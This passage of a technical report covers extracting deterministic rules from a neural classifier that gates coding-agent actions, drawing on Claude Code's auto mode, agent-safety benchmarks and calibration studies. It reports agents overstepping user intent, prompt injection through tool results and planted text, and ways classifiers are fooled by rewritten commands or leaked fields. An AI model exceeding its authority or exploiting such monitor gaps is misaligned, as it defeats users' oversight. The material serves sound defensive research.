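# Extracting deterministic rules from a neural classifier's confident decisions about AI agent actions

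## Agent actions, the classifiers that judge them, and why anyone wants rules

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task using tools, for example by running shell commands, editing files, fetching web pages or calling outside services. An *agent action* is one such operation with its arguments, such as running `rm -rf build/` or editing `src/cart.js`. Some actions cause irreversible damage, such as deleting a database or posting a password to a public site. Agent software therefore usually includes a *gate*, a component that decides whether each action may run before it does. The gate's decision, called a *verdict*, is to allow the action, block it, or send it to a person for review.

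The simplest gate is a person clicking "approve", but it works badly when there are many prompts. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, but when Anthropic replaced one prompt in the middle of a session with a plainly dangerous command in an experiment, 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it.

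A *classifier* can judge actions in place of the person. Here, a classifier is any learned model that outputs a verdict on an action, whether a small network trained on labelled examples or a large language model with a policy in its prompt. Many classifiers also output a *confidence*, a score for the verdict. A *rule* assigns a fixed verdict to a combination of *predicates*, which are yes-or-no tests that code can compute. An example is "If the command deletes files and the target path is outside the project, block." A rule always gives the same verdict for the same input. Rule extraction derives rules from a classifier. The reasons for doing this are easiest to see in a gate that already uses both rules and a classifier.

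### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a research preview on a single subscription plan. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode, according to Anthropic's current user documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

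Every action goes through a fixed order of checks, which Anthropic describes in the same documentation. The user's own permission rules, which match patterns in commands and tools, come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the action through. Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one for all Python commands, because it would let almost any action bypass the classifier. Next, read-only actions and edits inside the working directory pass automatically, except for writes to a few protected paths. The classifier judges the remaining actions, mainly shell commands, network requests, calls to external tools and file operations outside the project. Anthropic notes in its engineering account that most actions never reach the classifier, so plain rules already decide most cases and the learned model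 handles those with real potential for harm.

The classifier receives only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (minus simple lookups such as file reads) and the project's standing instructions, which are in a file named CLAUDE.md. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving an action. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain text that an attacker wrote to hijack the agent. But without those results, the classifier can lack information it needs. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up.

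The model then works in two stages. The first is a fast filter, which is told to err towards blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. The model reads the same input again and reasons step by step only if the filter flags the action. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the reasoning stage cut this to 0.4%, but the classifier then missed more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic ran the classifier on Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, and the September documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default.

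By default the classifier blocks:

- downloading code and running it straight away;
- sending sensitive data to outside endpoints;
- production deploys and mass deletion in cloud storage;
- force-pushes, which overwrite a repository's history;
- commands such as `git reset --hard` that would throw away uncommitted work.

The full list is far longer and has grown from release to release. The classifier allows, among other things, file operations in the working directory, installation of dependencies the project already declares, read-only web requests, and ordinary pushes to the current repository.

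Anthropic calls these entries rules in a looser sense, since they are English prose, as its configuration guide explains, and a language model decides whether each one applies. A few blocks are absolute, including the built-in one on sending private data out. The user can lift most of the others by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" does not.

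The classifier's 0.4% rate of false blocks comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With a sample this small, the underlying rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it took something like "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push.

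Results varied much more in later tests. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most of the 1,053 testers had approved. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The classifier did far worse in a stress test by Zimo Ji and colleagues, who gave the agent system-administration requests with deliberately vague targets. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of that work, reports a miss rate of 81.0% and a false-block rate of 19.8% over 253 actions. Some of the misses were actions that skip the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% on the 160 actions in the classifier's tier.

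These numbers are less contradictory than they look, because the classifier is good at spotting obviously dangerous commands but poor at deciding whether a loosely worded request covers a particular target. Rules drawn from its decisions might reproduce how it treats clearly dangerous and clearly routine actions, but they are unlikely to help determine what a vague request meant.

### What rules do better, and where they fall short

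The obvious attraction of rules is that they are faster and use less computing. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a median wait of 3.3 seconds per command for a language model that judged commands from the dialogue. An agent that issues hundreds of commands would face that kind of wait hundreds of times. The clearest comparison comes from Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026), though the system it describes labels data fields for privacy and does not gate agents. In that system, a rule answers in single-digit milliseconds, while the language model behind the rules takes seconds and uses roughly 400 times the computing. The ratio may well differ for a coding agent, but it is hard to imagine the language model being faster or using less computing than a rule.

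A rule also gives the same result every time it is applied to the same action, while a language model's judgment can vary across runs, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation of their own gate. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier treats a user's "don't push" as a boundary only while the message stays in the transcript. Claude Code compresses the conversation in long sessions, which can remove the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

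Rules also make decisions easier to audit. When a rule fires, the matched condition fully explains the decision, and anyone with the old version of the rule can run it again. Engineers at Meta reconstructed one past classification from its stored trace and the versions in force at the time, without calling the model. Auto mode provides less information. In most sessions the blocked agent receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", although the notice to the user may name the prose rule that matched.

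Rules handle variation in agent actions less well than classifiers do. A rule that requires confirmation for commands beginning with `git push` does not match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another directory. A narrow allow rule can let a destructive flag through because its author never thought of that flag. Anthropic, by contrast, prompts its classifier model to evaluate what a script does when the agent writes one and then runs it.

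Rules and classifiers both miss some harm. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, a routine request to rebuild a project. In one project the `clean` step deletes old build files, but in another it deletes the source code and the repository's history. The command is identical because a separate file, the Makefile, defines what `clean` does. They built 102 tasks around harm hidden in this way and ran auto mode on them with substitute models, GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.6% with no gate. Because the models were substitutes, the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's own classifier. It still shows a limit of extraction, since a rule that tests the same command text as the classifier will share its blind spot.

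People already write rules by hand, but often badly. According to Anthropic, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

Careful engineers can do much better when the agent's task is bounded. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) examined three benchmarks for agents with a fixed job, such as booking flights. It found that code could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements, and that simple checks were enough for 95% of those. But these requirements had already been written down. Of the 80 agent benchmarks the paper reviewed, 85% stated no verifiable requirements, and the rest all covered agents with a narrow job. A coding agent's job is open-ended,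 and a log of classifier decisions may be the closest thing it has to a written policy, which is the best argument for extracting rules from the log.

### Extracting rules from confident decisions

Rule extraction turns a trained model's behaviour into explicit conditions that a person can read and a computer can run. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example from lending: if employed = no, then loan application = rejected. Such rules may only explain the model, or they may replace it. *RuleChef* (Kovács and two colleagues, 2026) uses rules as a replacement in text classification and in finding names in text, converting what a language model knows about the task into fast, deterministic rules that people can edit.

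This report covers a partial replacement for the classifier, with rules extracted only from its confident decisions. For other actions the rules *abstain*, meaning they give no verdict and pass the action to a *fallback*, which may be the classifier itself, a person or a fixed default. The rule set's *coverage* is the share of all actions on which it gives a verdict. A coverage of 60% can be a good result.

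Extraction is limited to confident decisions because a classifier's verdicts on borderline cases depend on details of the conversation and may change if the classifier is run again. A rule fitted to them would partly copy noise. Verdicts on routine test runs tend to form patterns that a few predicates can capture. Confidence is an imperfect way to separate routine cases from borderline ones, because a high score need not mean a high chance of being right (the match between the two is called calibration).

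Hong and colleagues argue that a guardrail whose specification comes from a language model remains probabilistic, even if it looks deterministic, and so guarantees nothing. This objection applies to extracted rules in general, but it is only partly right about them. An extracted rule runs the same way every time, but its content came from the classifier, so if the classifier misjudged a whole type of action, the rule will repeat the error.

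For that reason, a rule set needs two grades. *Fidelity* is the share of actions on which the rules agree with the classifier. *Correctness* is the share on which they agree with labels that people have reviewed independently. Both cover only the actions that the rules decide.

Suppose a rule allows every push to the branch the agent is working on, and it matches 100 actions. The classifier allowed 99 of them and blocked one, so the rule's fidelity is 99%. Reviewers then read all 100 and find that eight of the pushes the classifier allowed contained a file of passwords, and that the one it blocked was harmless. The rule's correctness is therefore 92%, and the classifier's is 91%. The rule avoided the classifier's mistake on the harmless push but repeated its mistakes on the eight pushes that mattered most. Fidelity doesn't show either result because it measures only how often the rule agrees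 with the classifier.

### A log of 10,000 actions

An invented log will make the steps concrete. A software company has run a coding agent for some weeks behind a classifier that judged every action, with no rules in front of it. The log holds 10,000 actions: 7,000 shell commands, 2,000 file edits and 1,000 web requests or calls to outside services. The classifier allowed 9,000 of them, blocked 600 and sent 400 to a person for review. Each entry also carries a confidence between 0 and 1, much like the score that the model in Wu and colleagues' gate returns with its decisions. Five entries look like this:

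| Action | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | allow | 0.99 |
| Edit `src/cart.js` | allow | 0.98 |
| `git push --force origin main` | block | 0.97 |
| `make clean && make` | allow | 0.81 |
| `rm -rf "$OUT"` | review | 0.55 |

The last entry is uncertain because the folder to delete depends on a variable whose value the command does not show. The log records the classifier's decisions, but nobody has yet checked whether they are correct. All the numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

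From this log to a working rule set, the pipeline runs as follows:

1. Describe each action by predicates that code can compute.
2. Select the decisions on which the classifier was confident enough.
3. Extract candidate rules, by querying the classifier, reading its weights or mining the log.
4. Look for counterexamples and repair the rules that fail on them.
5. Send whatever the rules leave undecided to a fallback.
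6. Grade the rules on held-out actions, which carry reviewed labels and played no part in any earlier step.

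## Describing an action in terms a rule can test

Before any rule runs, code turns the action into a row of yes-or-no values, one for each predicate, and the rule assigns a verdict based only on that row. Two actions with the same row always get the same verdict, even if one is harmless and the other destroys a database, and no extraction method can produce a rule that separates them. Such pairs are called twin actions and come up again under coverage gaps. Twelve predicates can separate at most 4,096 kinds of action, and in practice far fewer, because many combinations never occur.

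### From command text to facts

File edits and web requests usually reach the gate as a tool name with named arguments, so code can read the fields directly. A shell command is harder because the whole action is one string. Take a harmless deletion from the software company's log. The project is in `/home/ana/shop`, the user has written "delete the build folder and build again", and the agent proposes this:

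`cd web && timeout 30 rm -rf ../build/`

The first step is to parse the string into two commands joined by `&&`, which means the second runs only if the first succeeds. This affects safety because, with a semicolon instead, `rm` would run even if there were no `web` folder. It would then run from the project's top folder, and `../build/` would point to a folder outside the project.

Next, code puts each command in a standard form, removing differences in notation that do not change the effect. It removes `timeout 30`, which only limits how long the inner command may run, and converts `-rf`, `-fr` and `--recursive --force` to the same two options. Claude Code does some of this before it applies a user's rules. According to Anthropic's permission documentation, it splits compound commands, so that each part needs its own permission, and strips a fixed list of wrappers that includes `timeout`.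 It does not strip runners such as `npx` or `docker exec`, so a broad allow rule for one of these permits whatever command follows it.

The third step resolves paths and destinations. Starting from `/home/ana/shop/web`, `../build/` means `/home/ana/shop/build`. This step must also follow symbolic links, since a link inside the project can lead to a file outside it. Claude Code applies an allow rule only if both the requested path and the file it resolves to match, but applies a deny rule if either matches. Extracted rules should work the same way, because wrongly allowing an action can do damage, while wrongly blocking one usually only causes an interruption.

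The standard form describes what the command will do but not whether anyone wanted it, so the last step adds the user's request, the origin of each argument and the agent's earlier actions as context. Here the user named the folder, and the agent's build command created it earlier in the session.

These steps fail on some commands. In the log entry `rm -rf "$OUT"`, the target is unknown, so code cannot determine whether the predicate "the target is outside the project" is true. Recording "no" would let the command match an allow rule. A simple remedy is to add a predicate for whether code could resolve every target, and to require it in every rule that allows a deletion. Similarly, when Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it asks for approval rather than treating the command as read-only.

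Even a successful parse can be wrong about what will run. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight production coding agents, and in all of them the checker and the shell used different parsers on the same string. The paper proposes ShellPlan, which compiles a command once and runs exactly the plan it checked.

### The same action in another notation

The classifier's decisions, which the rules will copy, may also depend on the notation used for an action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested this in *TOOLROSETTA* on 1,938 labelled steps from two benchmarks: AgentDojo, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and AgentHarm, where the user's request is itself malicious. Both benchmarks present an action as a tool name with arguments in JSON, a structured text format. Their program rewrote each action as a Python call and as a shell command, without changing the request,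 the history or the label. It then parsed each new version back and accepted it only if the tool and arguments matched the original.

Eleven classifiers classified the results, along with two placebo versions that measured how much verdicts change without a relevant change in the input. One placebo added a trailing space to the action, and the other added the definition of the Python tool but left the action unchanged. The trailing space alone changed the verdict of TS-Guard, a small model trained to judge agent steps, on 3.4% of the AgentDojo steps.

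The shell version had a much larger effect on four of the five specialised classifiers. It raised the share of harmless AgentDojo steps that they blocked:

| Classifier | Rise in false blocks, Python form (points) | Rise in false blocks, shell form (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 5.1 | 47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 18.7 | 29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 13.4 | 26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 5.3 | 21.2 |
| StepGuard | 0.9 | 0.3 |

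TS-Guard's false-block rate rose from 7.8% to 29%. It also caught somewhat more of the unsafe steps, but not nearly enough to offset the extra false blocks. TS-Guard's result is the easiest of the four to interpret, because the other three classifiers normally judge whole plans or trajectories and did poorly even on the original notation. Error rates for the large general-purpose models Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 moved by no more than 3.4 points under either form. With only five specialised classifiers, it is hard to tell why StepGuard held up.

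A forty-line parser removes the problem by restoring the shell command to its standard form, the original call, before classification. The classifier then gives its original verdict because it receives exactly the same input as before. The parser works because a program wrote the shell commands in one regular style, but real agents write far less regular code.

A log that mixes notations could therefore lead to faulty rules. If a classifier like TS-Guard had judged the software company's actions, it would have blocked harmless shell commands more often than the same actions written in JSON, and extraction might produce a rule against shell commands in general. Putting actions in standard form before the classifier judges them, as well as before the rules test them, would help prevent this.

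A classifier's verdicts can also depend on the agent's stated reasoning. Removing that reasoning raised AgentDoG's false-block rate on AgentDojo by about 12 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by about 3. If the predicates leave the reasoning out, rules can't reproduce the verdicts that depend on it. Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's prose, so its verdicts should be easier to reproduce with rules in this respect.

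### Four kinds of predicate

After these steps, the deletion of the build folder becomes a row like this:

| Predicate | Kind | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains `rm -rf` | text pattern | yes |
| The command deletes files | parsed structure | yes |
| Code could resolve every target | parsed structure | yes |
| Every target is inside the project | parsed structure | yes |
| Git tracks a file in the target | parsed structure | no |
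| The agent created the target earlier in the session | session history | yes |
| The user asked for this deletion | question answered by a model | yes |

A candidate rule might allow a deletion when code could resolve every target, all the targets are inside the project, git tracks nothing in them, and the agent created them. Without the last condition, which is easy to forget, the rule would also allow the agent to delete a source file that the user had written but not yet committed. Someone has to supply predicates like these, and AutoSpec, a system covered under rule repair, has a library of them.

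**Text patterns** are the easiest to write and run, but they miss variants, as the `git push` rule did earlier. Patterns on a command's arguments also miss variants, and Anthropic calls them "fragile". For example, a pattern meant to limit the download tool `curl` to GitHub fails if the address starts with `https` or follows an option. Anthropic also warns that a deny rule on command text is not a security boundary.

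**Parsed structure** covers the program, its options, its resolved targets and facts about them that code can look up. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what such facts add. Its system judges one shell command at a time, without the user's request or the history. It puts the command in standard form, builds a syntax tree, looks up what kind of operation the program performs, resolves the paths and checks 139 patterns of known risky commands. It also separates reading from writing, so displaying a system file counts as low risk but changing one does not. The system adds up weighted scores, whereas an extracted rule would combine yes-or-no values, but both use the same facts.

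On 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, the version without a language model caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked six safe ones. A baseline of 22 text patterns caught only 17.3%, with no false blocks. Liu and colleagues then removed one kind of evidence at a time:

| Evidence removed | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| Syntax tree and structure | 73.2% | 1.8% |
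| Risk patterns | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| Paths | 52.7% | 1.5% |
| Kind of operation | 42.3% | 1.8% |

Evidence about what the command does and where it does it contributed most. The small drop for the syntax tree probably understates its value, since the other parts use its output. On a separate set of published exploit snippets, the 22 text patterns did better than the full system because such snippets tend to reuse the same destructive phrases. Even with every kind of evidence, the system missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands.

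**Session history** includes the user's messages, earlier actions and their results. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. Nobody can write the recipient or the amount into a rule beforehand, because the agent learns them only by reading the transaction list. Without access to the history, a rule must either forbid payments or allow them to anyone. Access lets the rule require that the recipient and amount match a transaction the agent has read.

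Tiffany and colleagues tested policies of this kind, assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across 32 applications, the policies ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for a plain list of permitted tools. The gap was smaller on the shorter AgentDojo tasks, where the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks and the list ruled out 83–87%. Some of the gain comes from argument restrictions that don't depend on history.

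A few general operators cover many predicates about the past. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses three: PREVIOUS tests whether something held at the preceding relevant event, ONCE tests whether a matching event has ever occurred, and SINCE tests whether a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. For a coding agent, SINCE could express "no source file has changed since the tests last passed", which would be a sensible condition for allowing a push. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) has a similar predicate, Seq, which requires certain calls to have happened in order.

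The origin of an argument can matter more than its value. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. An attacker plants text that persuades the agent to pay the same amount to someone else. The tool and the amount are unchanged, so only the recipient reveals the attack. The paper's system sorts each argument into one of three classes: its value must come from the user's request or another trusted record, it must come from the output of a named tool, or the agent may choose it freely. A language model sets these requirements based on the request, but code compares the values when the agent calls the tool.

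These predicates need a log that stores more than the action, verdict and confidence in the example. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats a trustworthy record of the history as a prerequisite for rules that depend on it. Rules that depend on the state of the files need a record of that state too, because it may be impossible to find out weeks later whether git tracked a file when the agent tried to delete it. It is safest to compute the predicates when the gate decides and store the whole row.

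### Questions that a model answers

Some conditions are hard to check with ordinary code because they depend on what a text means, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document or whether a user's loosely worded message covers a particular deletion. For these, a predicate can send a narrow yes-or-no question to a language model and pass the answer to the rule. Only the step that combines the answers is then deterministic, because the model may answer the same question differently on different runs.

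*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a "decision gate" called JevAct that works this way. It checks agents in simulated customer service, not coding agents. Beforehand, a language model turns the written policy into yes-or-no questions, code that computes facts from tool results, and one Boolean expression for each tool. In the airline tasks, for example, the gate allows a cancellation only if all of the following hold:

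- the agent has the customer's ID and has retrieved the right reservation;
- none of its flights has departed;
- the agent knows the reason for cancelling;
- the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason;
- the customer asked for the cancellation and confirmed it.

Code also calculates the hours since booking, because Kev-27B, the model that answers the questions, is bad at arithmetic. Kev-27B reads the conversation and returns a probability of "yes" for each question. The gate counts an answer as "no" only when this probability is 0.05 or less, so uncertain answers count in favour of the call.

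In a replay of 260 labelled airline calls, 101 of them wrong, larger models caught more of the wrong calls. With the same questions and threshold, Kev-27B caught 32, a version with 9 billion parameters caught 10, and one with 0.8 billion caught none. Part of this gap arose because many inputs were longer than the smaller models could reliably handle. The models agreed much more on a different task, in which all three judged the same 609 moments when a telecom agent was about to give up. The smaller two reached the same decision as Kev-27B in 97.0% and 90.6% of cases.

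In a test on the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, most of the improvement came from the code checks. The agent completed 50.0% of tasks without the gate, 57.1% with the model's questions alone, 68.0% with the code checks alone and 72.0% with both. This was a single run on 50 tasks, so the difference between 68.0% and 72.0% could easily be chance. The figures measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the gate lets a call through unchecked once it has sent two drafts back.

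The gate is also limited by what its questions cover. They tested whether a call followed the airline's policy, not whether it did what the customer wanted. Of the 101 wrong calls, 42 broke none of the rules the questions tested, so a better model would not catch them.

This is a good reason for extracted rules to use code wherever code can decide. Asking a model also brings back some of the delay and computation that rules were supposed to save. Where a rule needs a model's answer, the team should keep the model version and prompt fixed, and log the answer so that an auditor can reproduce the verdict. As a further safeguard, a model's answer in Tiffany and colleagues' policies can only narrow what the other conditions permit. If an attacker tricks the model into approving a bad summary, the agent can still send only one email, and only to the recipient the user named.

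### Fields that give away the answer

A predicate can also cause label leakage, where a field already encodes the label that the rules are supposed to predict. Suppose the company's log also stores each command's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. The 600 blocked actions never ran, so their exit codes are blank. An extraction method would quickly find the rule "if the exit code is blank, block", which perfectly separates the blocked actions from the 9,000 allowed ones. But the gate checks actions before they run, when every exit code is blank, so the rule would block everything.

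Public test sets contain less obvious leaks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, found that in one set of AgentHarm steps, the name of the source subset determines all 731 labels. In 576 sessions from LinuxArena, a test environment for agents on live software systems, a random attack session has a shorter average command length than a random honest session about 91% of the time. Leaks also occur in test sets that don't involve agents. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) found that in one benchmark for models that read images, image size alone predicts the safety label with 82.3% accuracy.

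Other clues are harder to classify. All 352 unsafe steps in the AgentDojo set follow a tag that encloses text planted by the benchmark's attacks, but so do 321 of the 868 safe steps. The tag carries some real information about risk, though a deployed agent would probably never encounter that exact tag. Tool names pose a similar problem. A table that records the usual label for each tool scored 0.901 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe steps caught with the share of blocked steps that were unsafe. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested the table on a domain it had not covered, such as banking or travel, the score fell to 0.495, because few tools appear in more than one domain.

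A clue can predict the labels without affecting the classifier. To test whether tool names affect classifiers, Demirkiran and Ernstberger replaced them with meaningless codes in 64 AgentDojo steps, keeping the descriptions and arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5's block rate rose by 11.5 percentage points, and all the additional blocks were of safe steps. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose by only one point. Rules extracted from Haiku's verdicts could therefore depend on tool names in a way that rules extracted from Luna's mostly would not.

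The first check on any field is whether the gate will have its value before it decides, which rules out the exit code. Testing each remaining field on its own is also useful. If one field predicts the verdict almost as well as the full set, someone should be able to explain why. Meta masks certain fields for related reasons, as the section on log mining describes. For clues like tool names, the most informative test holds out a whole project or group of tools, because a random split of the log would put the same names and folders in both the training and test sets.

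## Selecting the decisions the classifier is sure of

Once every logged action has its row of predicates, the next step is to choose which of the classifier's verdicts to learn from. The usual method is to keep only the high-confidence verdicts. Whether this works depends on what the confidence score measures, which varies between kinds of classifier.

### Where the score comes from

A small trained network computes one raw score per verdict and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With raw scores a, b and r for allow, block and review, its confidence in allowing the action is:

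eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eʳ)

Raw scores of 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0 give a confidence of 0.93. The formula depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, so it doesn't guarantee that the network is right in 93% of such cases.

A language model can produce a similar number because it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. The confidence is the probability of the chosen verdict word divided by the total probability of all permitted verdict words. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so developers often prompt the model to output a confidence score instead. Another option is to run the model several times and use the share of runs that return the most common verdict.

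A threshold tuned on one of these scores does not carry over to another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have accurate token probabilities but inaccurate stated confidence, or the reverse.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a share p of the verdicts at that level is correct. No log holds enough verdicts at exactly 0.93 to test this directly, so researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

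ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − mean confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of verdicts in a bin, and N is the total. Suppose reviewers at the software company label 1,000 allow verdicts from the week after the log ends, without seeing the scores:

| Confidence | Verdicts reviewed | Wrong | Share correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 840 | 8 | 99% | 0.98 |
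| 0.80 to 0.95 | 100 | 18 | 82% | 0.90 |
| Below 0.80 | 60 | 24 | 60% | 0.72 |

The ECE is 0.84 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.06 × 0.12, or 2.4%.

Published results for guard models, which are language models trained to label chat messages as safe or unsafe, are much worse. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) computed confidence from token probabilities for nine models. The best average ECE was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports averages between 8.8% and 25.8% for 13 guard models, with the paper's own model the lowest. A single model's ECE can also vary a lot between datasets. Llama Guard 3's ranged from 2.5% to 26.6%. Results for agent actions may differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be better.

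For rule extraction, calibration errors matter most at high confidence, where several studies have found them. In the 2024 study, three of the guard models made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. One of these, WildGuard, detected jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE on them was 34.9%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that, for reasoning models, both stated confidence and token probabilities had most of their calibration error in the high-confidence region.

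The quality of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 general multiple-choice questions and computed the Brier score, the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, almost always stated a confidence near 25% or above 80%, which leaves few useful places for a threshold. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the stated confidence of language models used as judges greatly exceeded their actual correctness.

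Agreement over repeated runs is a coarse score, because eight runs with two possible verdicts can give only five values, from 4 of 8 to 8 of 8. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) reports a median AUC of 0.71 for eight-run agreement on medical and science questions, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time (chance would be 50%). A team with access to the judge's internal activations may do better with a probe, a small linear model that reads them. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found probes better calibrated than stated confidence or repeated runs, for about a tenth of the computation.

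Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant fitted on reviewed labels, and isotonic regression replaces each score with a fitted accuracy that never falls as the score rises. Meta likewise treats its classifier's raw score as a self-assessment and compares it with the share of correct answers on reviewed labels. For a two-verdict classifier, these corrections change the scores but leave the order of the actions essentially the same, so any wrong verdicts among the top scores stay there. A correction fitted on one kind of traffic may also fail on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges had not tested this.

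### Choosing the thresholds

Selective classification means accepting a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold. If K of N verdicts reach it and E of those are wrong, then:

- coverage = K / N
- selective risk = E / K

Coverage here is the share of verdicts kept, called the "kept share" below to distinguish it from a rule set's coverage. Lowering the threshold raises the kept share and usually the risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against kept share. For the company's allow verdicts, 1.0% of kept verdicts are wrong when the kept share is 84%, 2.8% when it is 94%, and 5.0% when it is 100%.

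Real curves can be much less favourable. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct, and tested each on a dataset it had not trained on. The three guardrails were wrong on 33–44% of decisions across 13 datasets, many of them full of attacks. The best estimator for each guardrail could keep only 24–36% of decisions at 10% risk, and 38–52% at 15%. The estimators ranked decisions fairly well, but their average calibration error was at least about 20 points, so the paper recommends setting thresholds by measured risk, not by the score's face value. A coding agent's traffic is mostly routine, so its curve should be better, but a team would have to measure it to know.

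The company first sets the highest error rate it will accept for each verdict, 2% for allow and 5% for block. The limit for allow is lower because wrong allows usually do more harm. A single limit for all verdicts could also miss a problem with blocks, because allows are so numerous that the overall error rate would hardly change if a tenth of the kept blocks were wrong.

Next, the company starts at a high threshold and lowers it, stopping before the error could plausibly exceed the limit. It judges each threshold by an upper bound on the error, because a small sample can have few errors by luck. The bound is the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors 5% of the time. At a threshold of 0.95, the reviewers find 8 errors in 840 allow verdicts, which gives an upper bound of 1.7%, within the limit. At 0.80, the observed error is already over the limit at 2.8%, so the company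 keeps the threshold at 0.95. The reviewers also label 300 block verdicts. A threshold of 0.93 keeps 220 of them, including four errors, which gives an upper bound of about 4%.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of downward search, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also uses human-labelled data to set a threshold that limits a judge's error. The guarantee in *Available Guardrails* holds only if the team fixes the scores and the order of the thresholds before it draws the labelled sample. The reviewed actions also have to resemble the traffic, and the company cannot reuse them later as held-out actions.

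The thresholds keep 7,560 of the log's 9,000 allow verdicts and 440 of its 600 block verdicts. The company drops all 400 review verdicts because many reflect doubt, and actions that no rule matches go to the fallback anyway. That leaves 8,000 of the 10,000 actions. If the log resembles the reviewed samples, 72 of the kept allows and 8 of the kept blocks are wrong, for a total of 80 labels, or 1%.

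### Eighty wrong labels

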